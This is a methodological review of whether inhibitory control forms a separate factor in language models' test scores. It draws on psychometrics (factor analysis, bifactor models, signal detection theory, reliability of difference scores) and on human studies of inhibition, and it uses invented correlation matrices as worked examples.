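# Inhibitory control as a separate factor in language model capability profiles

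## What a separate restraint factor would be

Inhibitory control is the ability to withhold a habitual, prompted or tempting response when the task calls for it. Psychologists measure it in people with short laboratory tests, and researchers now give text versions of those tests to large language models. Such a study produces a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each test. Some of the tests measure restraint, which here means any behaviour of holding back, while others measure abilities such as arithmetic, recall or vocabulary.

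Restraint would be a separate factor if models' scores on different restraint tests were correlated by more than general capability explains. Stronger models tend to score higher on nearly every test, so general capability alone could make models that pass one restraint test more likely to pass another. If restraint is a separate factor, a very capable model could still be poor at it, and nobody could tell from the model's other scores. Otherwise, a separate restraint score adds little.

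Psychologists also ask whether inhibitory control is a separate ability in people, and they still disagree. Their main tool is factor analysis, which infers unobserved variables, called factors, from the correlations among test scores.

### Three tests of holding back

In the Stroop test, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. Reading is habitual, so people who see GREEN in red ink are inclined to say "green" when the right answer is "red". *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013), a review of the human research, reports that people are slower and make more errors on such conflicting items. A language model reading text has no ink to see, so *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 13 human tests adapted for models, replaces the ink with a colour label. An item in that style might give the word GREEN with the label "red" and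 ask for the label. The usual measure is the interference score, which is performance without conflict minus performance with conflict on the same task. In *CogBattery*'s human comparison data, people got 97.6% of items right when word and colour agreed and 92.5% when they clashed, an interference score of about 5 points.

The flanker test asks about the middle item in a row and surrounds it with items that suggest another answer. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a version where the instruction is to say YES if the middle letter is C and NO if it is B. For the row C C C B C C C, the right answer is NO, but the six surrounding letters suggest YES.

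In a go/no-go task, people press a button for most stimuli and do nothing when a particular one appears. In Hou and colleagues' text version, the model answers PRESS for the "go" colour and WITHHOLD for anything else. If the go colour is blue, the right answer to "orange" is WITHHOLD. Diamond points out that go/no-go differs from most tests of inhibition because the person suppresses a response without making another. The text version loses that feature because the model has to write something, so it replaces PRESS with WITHHOLD.

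It is not clear that these three tests measure the same thing. Diamond notes that some psychologists doubt the Stroop test requires inhibition at all, and she considers go/no-go an unusual case of inhibitory control.

There is a similar uncertainty in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes to score AI systems on each one against a sample of adults. It places inhibitory control among the executive functions, the mental processes that steer behaviour toward a goal, alongside planning, cognitive flexibility and working memory. It defines inhibitory control as the ability to "change, withhold, or suppress learned or habitual responses" in favour of ones that suit the goal. Go/no-go tasks fit that definition well. But the framework lists the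 ability to ignore distracting information under attention, as "perceptual inhibition", and gives the handling of competing responses its own entry, "conflict resolution". A flanker item fits perceptual inhibition at least as well as inhibitory control, and a Stroop item could just as easily go under conflict resolution.

Burnell and colleagues offer the ten faculties as a hypothesis drawn from research on humans. They ran no factor analysis to check whether the faculties appear as separate factors in models' scores. In announcing the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*) count executive functions among the five abilities with the largest gap in existing evaluations, and invite researchers to build the missing tests. The framework's separate entry for inhibitory control is therefore an assumption left for others to test.

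### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone:

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a model's score on test $j$, rescaled so that the scores on each test have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The $f$s are the model's standings on the factors. Each $\lambda$ is a loading, which measures how strongly one test is related to one factor. The remainder $e_j$ is measurement error plus any skill that only test $j$ requires. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests that load at .6 and .7 should correlate at .42. The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

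Suppose that a large study of models gave the following correlations. The numbers are invented.

| | Stroop | Flanker | Go/no-go | Arithmetic | Recall | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 1 | .60 | .60 | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Flanker | .60 | 1 | .60 | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Go/no-go | .60 | .60 | 1 | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Arithmetic | .40 | .40 | .40 | 1 | .40 | .40 |
| Recall | .40 | .40 | .40 | .40 | 1 | .40 |
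| Vocabulary | .40 | .40 | .40 | .40 | .40 | 1 |

Call this the clustered matrix, and compare it with a flat matrix in which every correlation is .40.

One factor explains the flat matrix completely. Each test loads on it at $\sqrt{.40}$, or about .63, so the product of any two loadings is .40, the correlation between each pair of tests. A factor on which nearly all the tests in a battery load is called a general factor. The restraint tests correlate with each other, but Stroop correlates no more strongly with flanker than with vocabulary, so a restraint factor would have nothing left to explain.

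In the clustered matrix, the same general factor accounts for a correlation of .40 between every pair of tests. This leaves .20 unexplained between each pair of restraint tests and nothing unexplained between other pairs. A second factor explains the remaining .20 exactly if only the restraint tests load on it, each at $\sqrt{.20}$, or about .45. Among models with the same score on the general factor, any two restraint tests would still correlate at .33.

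Two thirds of the .60 correlation still reflects general capability. A researcher who gave models only the three restraint tests would find one strong factor with loadings of .77 and might well name it inhibitory control, although most of it would be general capability. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the data without the other columns.

The split into a general factor and a narrower one is a bifactor model:

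$$x_j = \lambda_j g + \gamma_j s + e_j$$

Every test loads on the general factor $g$, and only some, here the restraint tests, also load on the group factor $s$. In the standard version, the two factors do not correlate. *The Rediscovery of Bifactor Measurement Models* (Reise, 2012) dates the idea back more than 70 years and describes its recent return. The model is convenient here because it reduces the question to whether the $\gamma$s of the restraint tests are clearly above zero.

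The group factor needs careful naming because it is only what the restraint tests still share after the analyst removes what all the tests share. *Measuring the dark triad*, which discusses questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, notes that researchers often call the leftover factors by the names of the three traits. Calling the group factor in a bifactor model a "restraint factor" risks the same mistake, since a language model could score low on it and still pass most restraint tests through general capability.

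A second description also fits the clustered matrix perfectly. It has one factor for the restraint tests, with loadings of .77, and another for the remaining tests, with loadings of .63, and the two factors correlate at .82. From the same data, one reader may conclude from the .82 correlation that restraint is more or less the same thing as capability, while another may conclude from the group loadings of .45 in the first description that restraint is separate.

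### Finding factors and testing them

Exploratory factor analysis lets every test load on every factor, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, usually by looking at eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one dimension of the table, in units where a single test contributes 1. An old rule of thumb is to keep every dimension whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. Parallel analysis is stricter. It generates many tables of random numbers, the same size as the real one, and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

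*Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of an Arabic personality questionnaire, shows the two rules disagreeing. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, enough for the old rule. But 95% of the random tables stayed below 1.33 on that dimension, so parallel analysis kept four factors. (The researchers then extracted five anyway, largely because the theory behind the questionnaire has five.)

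Parallel analysis can also miss a real factor. The two largest eigenvalues of the clustered matrix are 3.22 and .78. In random tables of six columns, the second eigenvalue is typically a little above 1, so the standard procedure would keep one dimension and discard the restraint factor, however many models the study included. A variant that uses only the variance the tests share would detect the factor, given enough models. Hou and colleagues run both versions on their data.

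The standard version uses principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Principal components summarise all the variation in a table, including the part peculiar to each test, whereas factors account only for what the tests share. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* describes principal component analysis as a descriptive reduction technique and factor analysis as a measurement model, and adds that in practice they often give similar results. In the flat matrix, however, each test loads at .71 on the first component and .63 on the factor, and the component accounts for 50% of the total variance while the factor accounts for 40%.

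In the clustered matrix, the first component explains 54% of the variance. A common headline result, that one component explains about half of the variance, is therefore about equally likely with or without a separate restraint factor.

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst has to choose how to orient them, a step called rotation. Rotation changes every loading but not the fit, so the fit can't determine which rotation to use. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each factor has a few large loadings and many small ones. Oblimin rotation, which Hou and colleagues use, allows the factors to correlate. This seems more natural for abilities that all improve as models get stronger, but the name an analyst gives a factor depends on which rotation they use.

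Confirmatory factor analysis works in the other direction. The researcher writes down in advance which tests load on which factors, fits that model, and checks how far the correlations it implies lie from the observed ones. The statistic $\chi^2$ measures the total misfit. A correct model should have a $\chi^2$ close to its degrees of freedom, $df$, which count roughly the number of ways in which the model could have turned out wrong. Two indices put the excess on a readable scale:

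$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(N-1)}}$$

$M$ stands for the model under test, $B$ for a baseline model in which no two tests correlate, and $N$ for the number of test-takers. If $\chi^2_M$ is less than $df_M$, the difference is treated as zero. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect model, and analysts usually look for .95 or more. For the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), values below about .06 are considered good and values above .10 poor.

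In *Factor Structure and Psychometric Properties of the Anxiety Sensitivity Index-3*, a bifactor model clearly fit better than a one-factor model. The data were 1,507 people's answers to a questionnaire about fear of anxiety symptoms. The bifactor model had a CFI of .975 and an RMSEA of .045, compared with .822 and .112 for the one-factor model.

The picture is much less clear with six tests. Ignoring sampling error, a single factor fitted to the clustered matrix, which contains a restraint factor by construction, gives a CFI of about .97, which looks fine, and an RMSEA of about .09, which looks doubtful. The one-factor model fits this well because the loadings of the restraint tests rise to .76 and the others fall to .56, which absorbs most of the discrepancy. Bifactor models, conversely, often fit well even when some other structure produced the data, because their extra loadings make them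 flexible. A good CFI for a bifactor model is therefore weak evidence for a restraint factor, and the size of the group loadings deserves more attention.

### Telling ability from caution

A test-taker can do well on the no-go trials of a go/no-go test either by telling the two kinds of trial apart or by being reluctant to press at all. The discussion so far takes the scores at face value, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

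Signal detection theory separates the two. Call a press on a go trial a hit and a press on a no-go trial a false alarm, and write $H$ and $F$ for the rates at which they occur. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, $d'$, is the ability to tell the cases apart, and it is 0 for someone who cannot do so at all. The response threshold, $c$, is how readily the test-taker responds, with negative values for a lean toward responding and positive values for a lean toward holding back.

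*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The $z$ values are 1.50 and −0.50, so $d'$ is 2.00 and $c$ is −0.50. If $d'$ stays at 2.00 and the threshold $c$ moves to +0.50, hits drop to 69.15% and false alarms to 6.68%. A test-taker with the second threshold presses on 7% of no-go trials instead of 31%, and so looks far more restrained, but is no better at telling go from no-go. On a test with equal numbers of go and no-go trials, either threshold gives 81% correct.

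Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the separation is clean only if the internal evidence on which the test-taker decides is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of trial, and that this can't be checked with a plain yes/no test. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite $z$ value, which is a problem because some models make no false alarms. Hou and colleagues handle this by adding .5 to the count of events and 1 to the count of trials, so 0 false alarms in 100 trials becomes a rate of about .005.

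A battery of restraint tests that records only how often each model holds back could produce a factor that reflects caution rather than inhibitory control. If some models are cautious across the board and others are eager, scores on the tests will correlate. If general capability doesn't explain that correlation, factor analysis will produce a second factor, and a model could score highest on it by declining everything. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, and they leave propensities out of their ten faculties. To detect inhibitory control, a test needs trials on which holding back is the wrong answer, and a score that counts them.

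### Three requirements

Psychologists ask two things of any group of tests that supposedly measures one concept. The tests should correlate strongly with each other, which is convergent validity, and they should correlate less strongly with tests of other concepts, which is discriminant validity. Applied to language models, with one addition, this gives three requirements for a separate restraint factor:

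1. Tests of restraint must correlate with each other across models.
2. They must still do so after the analyst has removed general capability.
3. Scores on them must predict restraint on new tasks or in new models, and do it better than general capability alone.

The flat matrix meets the first requirement but not the second, so a correlation between two restraint tests is only weak evidence of a separate restraint factor. Checking the second requirement takes a battery with many other tests, because they are needed to estimate the general factor.

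The clustered matrix meets both, but it would still leave room for doubt. Its three restraint tests might correlate because they share a format, such as a forced choice between two words. A test built for people may also relate to the underlying ability differently in models (the problem of measurement invariance). And models come in families that share a developer, training data or base weights, so a quirk common to one developer's models can be mistaken for a factor.

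A prediction criterion is harder to meet by chance. Hou and colleagues test it by holding out one model family at a time. Using only the remaining families, they learn to predict a task's score from the first principal component of the other 12 tasks, which stands in for general capability. They then add the average score on the tasks in the same cognitive group, after removing what that component explains, and check whether this improves predictions for the held-out family.

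## Latent-variable studies of inhibition in people

Much of the research on an inhibition factor in people goes back to a study of 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado. In *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake and colleagues (2000) tested whether inhibition, working memory updating and task switching are one ability or several. No single test could settle this, because test scores also depend on other abilities, a problem psychologists call task impurity. A person's Stroop score, for example, depends on how fast they see colours and speak as well as on how well they keep from saying the printed word. Miyake and colleagues therefore chose three dissimilar tasks for each function and used confirmatory factor analysis to extract the factor, or latent variable, that the three tasks shared.

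The three inhibition tasks were Stroop, antisaccade and stop-signal. The Stroop score was the extra time people needed to name the ink colour of a clashing colour word, compared with a row of asterisks. In the antisaccade task, a black square flashed on one side of the screen, and then an arrow appeared on the other side for 150 milliseconds. People who reflexively glanced at the square were likely to miss the arrow. In the stop-signal task, people sorted words into animals and non-animals as fast as they could, but were supposed to press nothing if they heard a tone, which played on a quarter of the trials. They pressed anyway on about two thirds of those trials. An updating task asked for the last four letters of a list of unpredictable length. One of the switching tasks measured how much longer people took to alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3 than to do only one of them.

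A model with three correlated factors fitted very well ($\chi^2$ = 20.29 on 24 degrees of freedom, CFI = 1.00). The correlations between the factors ranged from .42 to .63. A model with a single factor for all nine tasks fitted significantly worse ($\chi^2$ = 36.17 on 27 degrees of freedom, CFI = .89). Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three functions are related but distinct.

Inhibition and updating were the hardest pair to separate. When the researchers forced those two factors to be identical, $\chi^2$ rose by 4.00, just past the conventional threshold of 3.84 for a significant rise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two factors ran from .30 to .96. The correlations between individual tasks, which the researchers give in an appendix, show why the separation was so narrow:

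| | Antisaccade | Stop-signal | Stroop | Keep track (updating) | Tone monitoring (updating) | Letter memory (updating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisaccade | 1 | .19 | .20 | .12 | .26 | .22 |
| Stop-signal | .19 | 1 | .18 | .10 | .09 | .04 |
| Stroop | .20 | .18 | 1 | .11 | .16 | .18 |

The antisaccade task correlated more strongly with two of the updating tasks than with either of the other inhibition tasks. On average, the inhibition tasks correlated at .19 with each other, .14 with the updating tasks and .09 with the switching tasks. If the inhibition tasks share a factor, they should correlate most strongly with each other, as they did on average, but with 137 people each correlation has a standard error of about .09.

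If one factor underlies the three inhibition tasks, these correlations imply loadings of roughly .46 for antisaccade, .41 for stop-signal and .44 for Stroop. The loadings in the full model differ somewhat because they also depend on correlations with the other six tasks. Squaring the rough loadings shows that the factor explains about a fifth of the variation between people on each task.

### The common executive factor

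Twelve years later, the same group had dropped the separate inhibition factor. In *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, Miyake and Friedman (2012) review results from a large sample of twins who also completed nine tasks. They fitted a version of the bifactor model, with a common factor for all nine tasks. The updating and switching tasks each kept their own factor as well, but the inhibition tasks did not, because the inhibition factor correlated almost perfectly with the common factor and left no remaining variance for a separate factor to explain. They report the same result in two samples of students.

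"Common" here means common to the nine executive tasks, which included no arithmetic or vocabulary, so this factor is not the general factor of a broad test battery. Miyake and Friedman interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to steer lower-level processing. In the Stroop test, for example, people have to keep the goal of naming the ink color active despite their tendency to read the word. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, a review that adopts this framework, adds that stopping itself may be relatively automatic. In that case, most people who do badly on inhibition tests do so because they fail to keep the goal active.

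The same result could also mean that the common factor is inhibition itself, present in every executive task. Miyake and colleagues had suggested in 2000 that updating may require people to suppress outdated items, and that switching may require them to suppress the previous task. A near-perfect correlation between the two factors can't show which interpretation is correct. On either one, inhibition tests measure nothing beyond general executive control.

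The common factor is somewhat related to restraint outside these tasks. When the twins were toddlers, researchers showed them a glitter wand and told them not to touch it for 30 seconds. At 17, the children who had been better at this scored .60 standard deviations higher on the common factor than the others. The two groups scored about the same on the updating factor, but the more restrained group scored .42 standard deviations lower on the switching factor, perhaps because people who hold a goal firmly find it harder to drop. The common factor also correlated at −.35 with behavioural disinhibition, a general vulnerability to problems such as substance use and conduct disorder.

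In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, Löffler and colleagues (2024) built a common factor from task conditions that demand executive control and compared it with performance on simple speeded choices that demand little or none. Performance on the simple choices explained the factor completely. If this holds in general, the apparent control ability in these batteries is mostly speed of information processing, and the common factor need not be goal maintenance or inhibition.

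### Failures to find a coherent factor

Several groups have replicated the original three-factor model. *Miyake Revisited* (2026), a validation of an open-source test battery, cites replications in young adults, children and older adults, but also several studies that found no inhibition-specific factor. Other studies found an inhibition factor that was not coherent, meaning that it lacked substantial loadings from several tasks. If one task loads at .70 and the others below .40, the factor mostly reflects that one task.

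Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) gave eleven tasks to younger and older adults, with 107 people in the younger group according to Rey-Mermet (2022). The individual measures correlated only weakly with each other, and noise was not an obvious cause because their reliabilities were good. The best model had one factor for holding back habitual responses and another for resisting distraction, and it explained little of the variation. Older adults did worse on the first factor and better on the second, whereas a general decline in inhibition would have made them worse on both.

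In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) reanalysed summary data from factor analyses of executive tasks in 46 samples, with 9,756 people in total. The published models ranged from a single factor to a bifactor model without a separate inhibition factor, and the models researchers preferred varied with the age of the sample. In *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues take the reanalysis as evidence that the well-fitting models do not replicate, possibly because the samples were too small. The 2000 study's sample of 137 students would count as small by this standard.

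Gärtner and Strobel (2021), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, tried to reproduce the structure with 190 adults and six tasks. Three tasks were versions of those from 2000, and the other three, including a flanker test, required people to ignore distractors. No correlation between tasks exceeded .29. Stroop and flanker, two of the tests that researchers now give to language models, correlated at .03. A model with two related factors had a CFI of .82. Only three tasks loaded significantly, and the model left 77 to 95% of the variance in the tasks unexplained.

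That model's RMSEA of .055 meets the usual standard for good fit, but the index is a weak test when correlations are low. Even a model in which none of the six tasks correlated had an RMSEA of only .094, so there was little misfit for any model to remove. The CFI is more informative here because it measures improvement over that uncorrelated model.

*Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* (Paap, Anders-Jefferson and colleagues, 2020) examined whether laboratory scores relate to self-control in ordinary life. The 201 undergraduates in the study completed four tasks with arrows, including a flanker test, and filled in questionnaires on self-control and impulsivity. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted a composite of the interference scores, but neither questionnaire did. People may misjudge themselves on questionnaires, but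 the result gives little reason to treat an interference score as a measure of self-control in general.

The recent result most favourable to a separate inhibition factor comes from children. Carriedo, Rodríguez-Villagra and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity and processing speed*, tested 150 children at each of three ages, around 7, 11 and 15. Their chosen model had a single inhibition factor alongside factors for processing speed and working memory, and it fit reasonably well (CFI = .96). They conclude that inhibition explains part of the variation in the tasks after controlling for the other two factors. But of the eight inhibition measures, only stop-signal and a test of receptive attention loaded significantly at all three ages. Stroop and flanker did not load significantly at 7 or 11, and go/no-go did not at 15.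 The loadings also differed significantly between the age groups, so the tests lacked measurement invariance even among schoolchildren. When the researchers refitted their models with difference scores, the fit was poor.

### Impure tasks and different kinds of inhibition

Gärtner and Strobel think that task impurity probably explains their low correlations. Every inhibition task also requires skills unrelated to inhibition, and differences in those skills weaken the correlations between tasks. However, factor analysis is supposed to deal with this problem, and it does so for other executive functions. As Gärtner and Strobel acknowledge, updating and switching tasks also correlate weakly with each other, and researchers still extract factors with higher loadings from them.

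A more direct check is to model the impurity, as Rey-Mermet and several colleagues have done by putting trials with and without conflict into one bifactor model. All the trials load on a general factor, which captures vision, speed and everything else that both kinds of trial need. Only the conflict trials load on a second factor, where any differences in people's general ability to handle conflict should appear. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues review three such analyses and report that none produced a coherent second factor.

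Scores on antisaccade, stop-signal and go/no-go tasks are usually not difference scores, and nearly all studies report reliabilities above .70 for them. But without a baseline to subtract, the scores also include general speed and alertness, so a reliable go/no-go score may be measuring something other than inhibition.

Inhibition may be two or three abilities rather than the single factor researchers have looked for. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, tested this in 220 adults by distinguishing between holding back a habitual response, resisting distractors, and resisting proactive interference, which is the intrusion of earlier material that is no longer relevant. The first two factors correlated at .67, high enough that the researchers merged them, and neither was related to the third.

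Later studies have not settled on the same division. Stahl and colleagues also found factors for response inhibition and distraction, but the two were not significantly correlated. In Carriedo and colleagues' study of children, the merged factor correlated with a factor for memory intrusions at .97 at age 7 and .88 at age 15, whereas Friedman and Miyake had found the two unrelated in adults. Researchers also classify tasks differently, with some using Stroop to test response inhibition and others using it to test distraction. In Gärtner and Strobel's data, the strongest correlation was between Stroop and a distractor task (.29), while Stroop and antisaccade, supposedly the same kind of task, correlated at .07.

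Paap and colleagues based their four tasks on a theory that distinguishes kinds of conflict. In one kind, two features of the stimulus clash, as when an arrow points up but sits below the centre of the screen. In another, the stimulus clashes with the response, as when an arrow that calls for the left key appears on the right. If each kind has its own control mechanism, tasks with the same kind of conflict should correlate more strongly. The correlations gave little support to this prediction. In an exploratory factor analysis, though, the three tasks where the arrow's own position was misleading formed a cluster. The flanker task, where the misleading information comes from neighbouring arrows, did not correlate with them.

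So small families of similar tasks may share something without there being a general ability common to all of them. This would also explain why the structure changes from study to study, as each battery samples different families. Such a pattern would count against a general inhibition factor as much as finding no correlations at all. Three versions of one spatial task might well produce a factor, but we could infer little from it about performance on the stop-signal task, and even less about the glitter wand task.

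Paap and colleagues repeat an older warning that a small interference score may not come from suppression, because a person could get the same score by attending more strongly to the ink color. Miyake and colleagues noted in 2000 that their own results were compatible with both mechanisms.

### Trading speed for accuracy

Most of these tasks ask people to be both fast and accurate, and people balance the two differently. If one person slows down on conflict trials and another makes mistakes, a score based on response time reflects only the first person's difficulty. The weak correlations could then come from differences in strategy.

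Gärtner and Strobel tried a simple correction, the inverse efficiency score, which is the mean time of correct responses divided by the proportion correct. Someone who averages 600 milliseconds with 90% correct gets a score of 667, the same as someone who averages 667 milliseconds and makes no errors. The correction helped a little, raising the CFI of the model with two related factors from .82 to .87 and the number of tasks that loaded significantly from three to four. The stop-signal and flanker tasks still did not load significantly.

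Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, went through more of the options. With 178 adolescents, they computed Stroop interference from several baselines, with and without inverse efficiency, and stopping speed by two methods. The response-time measures were generally uncorrelated however they calculated them. The one link was between stopping speed and the number of Stroop errors. (They had excluded 62 other students who performed poorly even on trials without conflict, many of them from the lowest academic streams. This may have removed some real differences in ability along with the boredom.)

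A more principled correction uses the diffusion model, which treats a choice between two responses as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is how fast useful evidence builds up. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since wider boundaries make responses slower and more accurate. A third parameter covers the time taken to see the stimulus and move a finger. Researchers estimate all three from the full set of response times and errors, which separates the drift rate from caution much as signal detection theory separates discrimination from the response threshold.

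Hedge and colleagues applied a version of this model with extra parameters for the early pull of distracting information. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty...*, report that in that analysis caution correlated at .54 between tasks and drift rate at .32, but the conflict parameters correlated at only .04. People were fairly consistent across tasks in how cautious they were, but hardly consistent in how they handled conflict. Each dataset contained only two or three Stroop-like tasks, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of inhibition. Still, it suggests a real risk that a factor found in a battery of restraint tasks will reflect caution.

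### The reliability of a difference

The remaining possibility is that the problem lies in the interference score itself. Almost everyone is slower on clashing Stroop items, so the effect is among the most dependable in psychology. That doesn't mean the test can rank people, because when nearly everyone shows an effect of similar size, there is little variation between people for a correlation to detect. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) called this the reliability paradox.

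Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from true differences between people, with random error making up the rest. Let $X$ be the score with conflict and $Y$ the score without it. Suppose that each has variance $\sigma^2$ and reliability $\rho$, that the two scores correlate at $r$, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

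Subtraction does not cancel the errors, because they are independent. Each condition contributes $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ of error variance, so the difference contains $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. What remains is true variance:

$$2\sigma^2(1-r) - 2\sigma^2(1-\rho) = 2\sigma^2(\rho - r)$$

The reliability of the difference is the ratio of true variance to total variance:

$$\rho_{X-Y} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

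If two conditions each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80, the difference between them has a reliability of (.90 − .80)/(1 − .80), or .50. If each condition has a variance of 100, 90 units are true variance and 10 are error. The subtraction removes most of the true variance, because the conditions share it, and leaves 20 units of true variance and 20 of error. The derivation does not depend on response times, so it also applies to an interference score computed from a language model's accuracy.

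Unreliable scores also weaken correlations. The observed correlation between two tests is about the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

If two interference scores each have a reliability of .50, a perfect true correlation would appear as .50, and a true correlation of .60 would appear as .30. Low reliability could therefore hide a strong correlation, but the published correlations remain low after correction. In the 2000 study, the reliabilities were .77 for antisaccade, .92 for stop-signal and .72 for Stroop, so the correlations of .18 to .20 rise only to between .22 and .27. In Gärtner and Strobel's data, Stroop had a reliability of .61 and flanker .47, so their correlation of .03 becomes .06. Even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about .17, would correct to about .32.

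Rey-Mermet, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interference control in working memory*, corrected their correlation matrix this way before fitting their models. Their 110 students took a set of inhibition tasks and three tests of how quickly people clear outdated items from working memory. The memory tests formed a factor, but the inhibition tasks did not, with or without the correction. Task-switching costs are difference scores too, yet Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues cite a median reliability of .82 for them and regard switching as a well-established factor.

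Longer tests are another remedy. In the worked example, doubling the number of trials would halve the error and raise the reliability from .50 to .67. Rouder and colleagues suggest 800 trials per condition, whereas Gärtner and Strobel's Stroop test had 80. Longer tests give more reliable scores, but in Hedge, Powell and Sumner's data most correlations between different tasks stayed below .30. Hundreds of extra trials may also make the task so routine that it no longer needs much control.

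Specialists still disagree about whether measurement error explains the low correlations between inhibition tasks. Rouder and colleagues (2023) used statistical models that separate trial-to-trial noise from true differences between people. The corrected correlations were low but also imprecise, and the researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the cause was noise or a true lack of shared variance.

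Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer then combined this approach with the diffusion model to account for both noise and speed–accuracy trade-offs. Their hierarchical model uses everyone's data to make each person's estimate more stable. It estimates the correlations between tasks at the same time, so they reflect the remaining uncertainty in those estimates. They reanalysed six datasets from younger and older adults, with three to eight tasks each. The correlations were fairly precise, but the measures still did not form a coherent factor. They conclude that the tasks really do share little.

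That result is the best current evidence that noise is not the main problem, though it depends on the assumption that a change in drift rate captures the control of conflict. The simple diffusion model behind it has no separate mechanism for distraction. Hedge and colleagues used a conflict model that does have one, and they also found almost no correlation. A recent study by Moretti and colleagues (2025) points the other way. They made the conflict itself stronger, which increases the true variance in the difference, and correlations between their two measures ranged from .11 to .66, depending on the manipulation and the score.

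### The attention-control reply

Some researchers accept that difference scores are faulty but keep the construct. Draheim, Engle and colleagues call it attention control, as do Burgoyne and colleagues, who treat it as a single ability that all such tasks measure. In 2021 and 2024, Draheim and colleagues replaced the interference score with a response deadline adjusted to each person. In the 2021 version, people did Stroop or flanker trials in blocks of 16. The time limit became shorter after a block with at least 15 correct answers and longer after any other block. The score was the person's final time limit. Neither rushing nor being too careful improves this score, because rushing causes errors, which lengthen the limit, and being too careful causes missed deadlines. The 2024 version adjusted the limit after every conflict trial and averaged response times over the last few reversals.

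These scores correlated substantially, and the models fitted well and produced coherent factors, unlike those based on interference scores. Rey-Mermet and her colleagues object that the method improves reliability but leaves the impurity problem unsolved. A short deadline means that the person does the whole task quickly and accurately. The deadline therefore reflects everything that conflict trials share with easy ones, which accounts for most of the variance. In the worked example above, the difference score keeps 20 units of true variance. The conflict condition alone has 90, but 80 of them are also present when there is no conflict.

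In a 2019 study, Rey-Mermet and colleagues combined response deadlines with difference scores. They set each person's deadline using neutral trials, such as a row of coloured Xs, which evened out differences in general speed. They then held the deadline fixed and compared error rates on trials with and without conflict. The measures showed no systematic correlations, and no well-fitting model had a coherent factor. Defenders of attention control can object that this design reintroduces the noise of difference scores. Deadlines may also change how people approach the task, which is a limitation for both sides.

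The two positions can be tested against each other by adding simple speeded choices, with nothing to inhibit, to the battery. If the deadline scores measure attention control, they should still correlate with one another after controlling for speed on the simple choices. Löffler and colleagues ran a similar test, but on standard executive tasks without Draheim's deadlines, and found that nothing separate from speed remained.

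## Experiments that give conflict tasks to models

Researchers who study inhibition in people disagree about whether those who do well on one conflict task also do well on others. Most researchers who give conflict tasks to language models test whether the models show interference at all, and how much they show compared with people. Models do show interference, often far more than people do. But these results describe averages, and whether inhibition is a separate factor in models depends on how models differ from one another.

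### Average effects and individual differences

Suppose four models take a Stroop test and a flanker test. The table gives invented interference scores, in percentage points of accuracy, for the Stroop test and for two possible outcomes of the flanker test.

| Model | Stroop | Flanker, outcome 1 | Flanker, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 30 |
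| D | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Every model shows interference on every test. The average in each column is 25 points, which is significantly above zero even with only four models (t = 3.87, p = .03). Stroop and flanker correlate at 0 in outcome 1 and at 1 in outcome 2, but a researcher who published only the averages and significance tests would report the same numbers for both.

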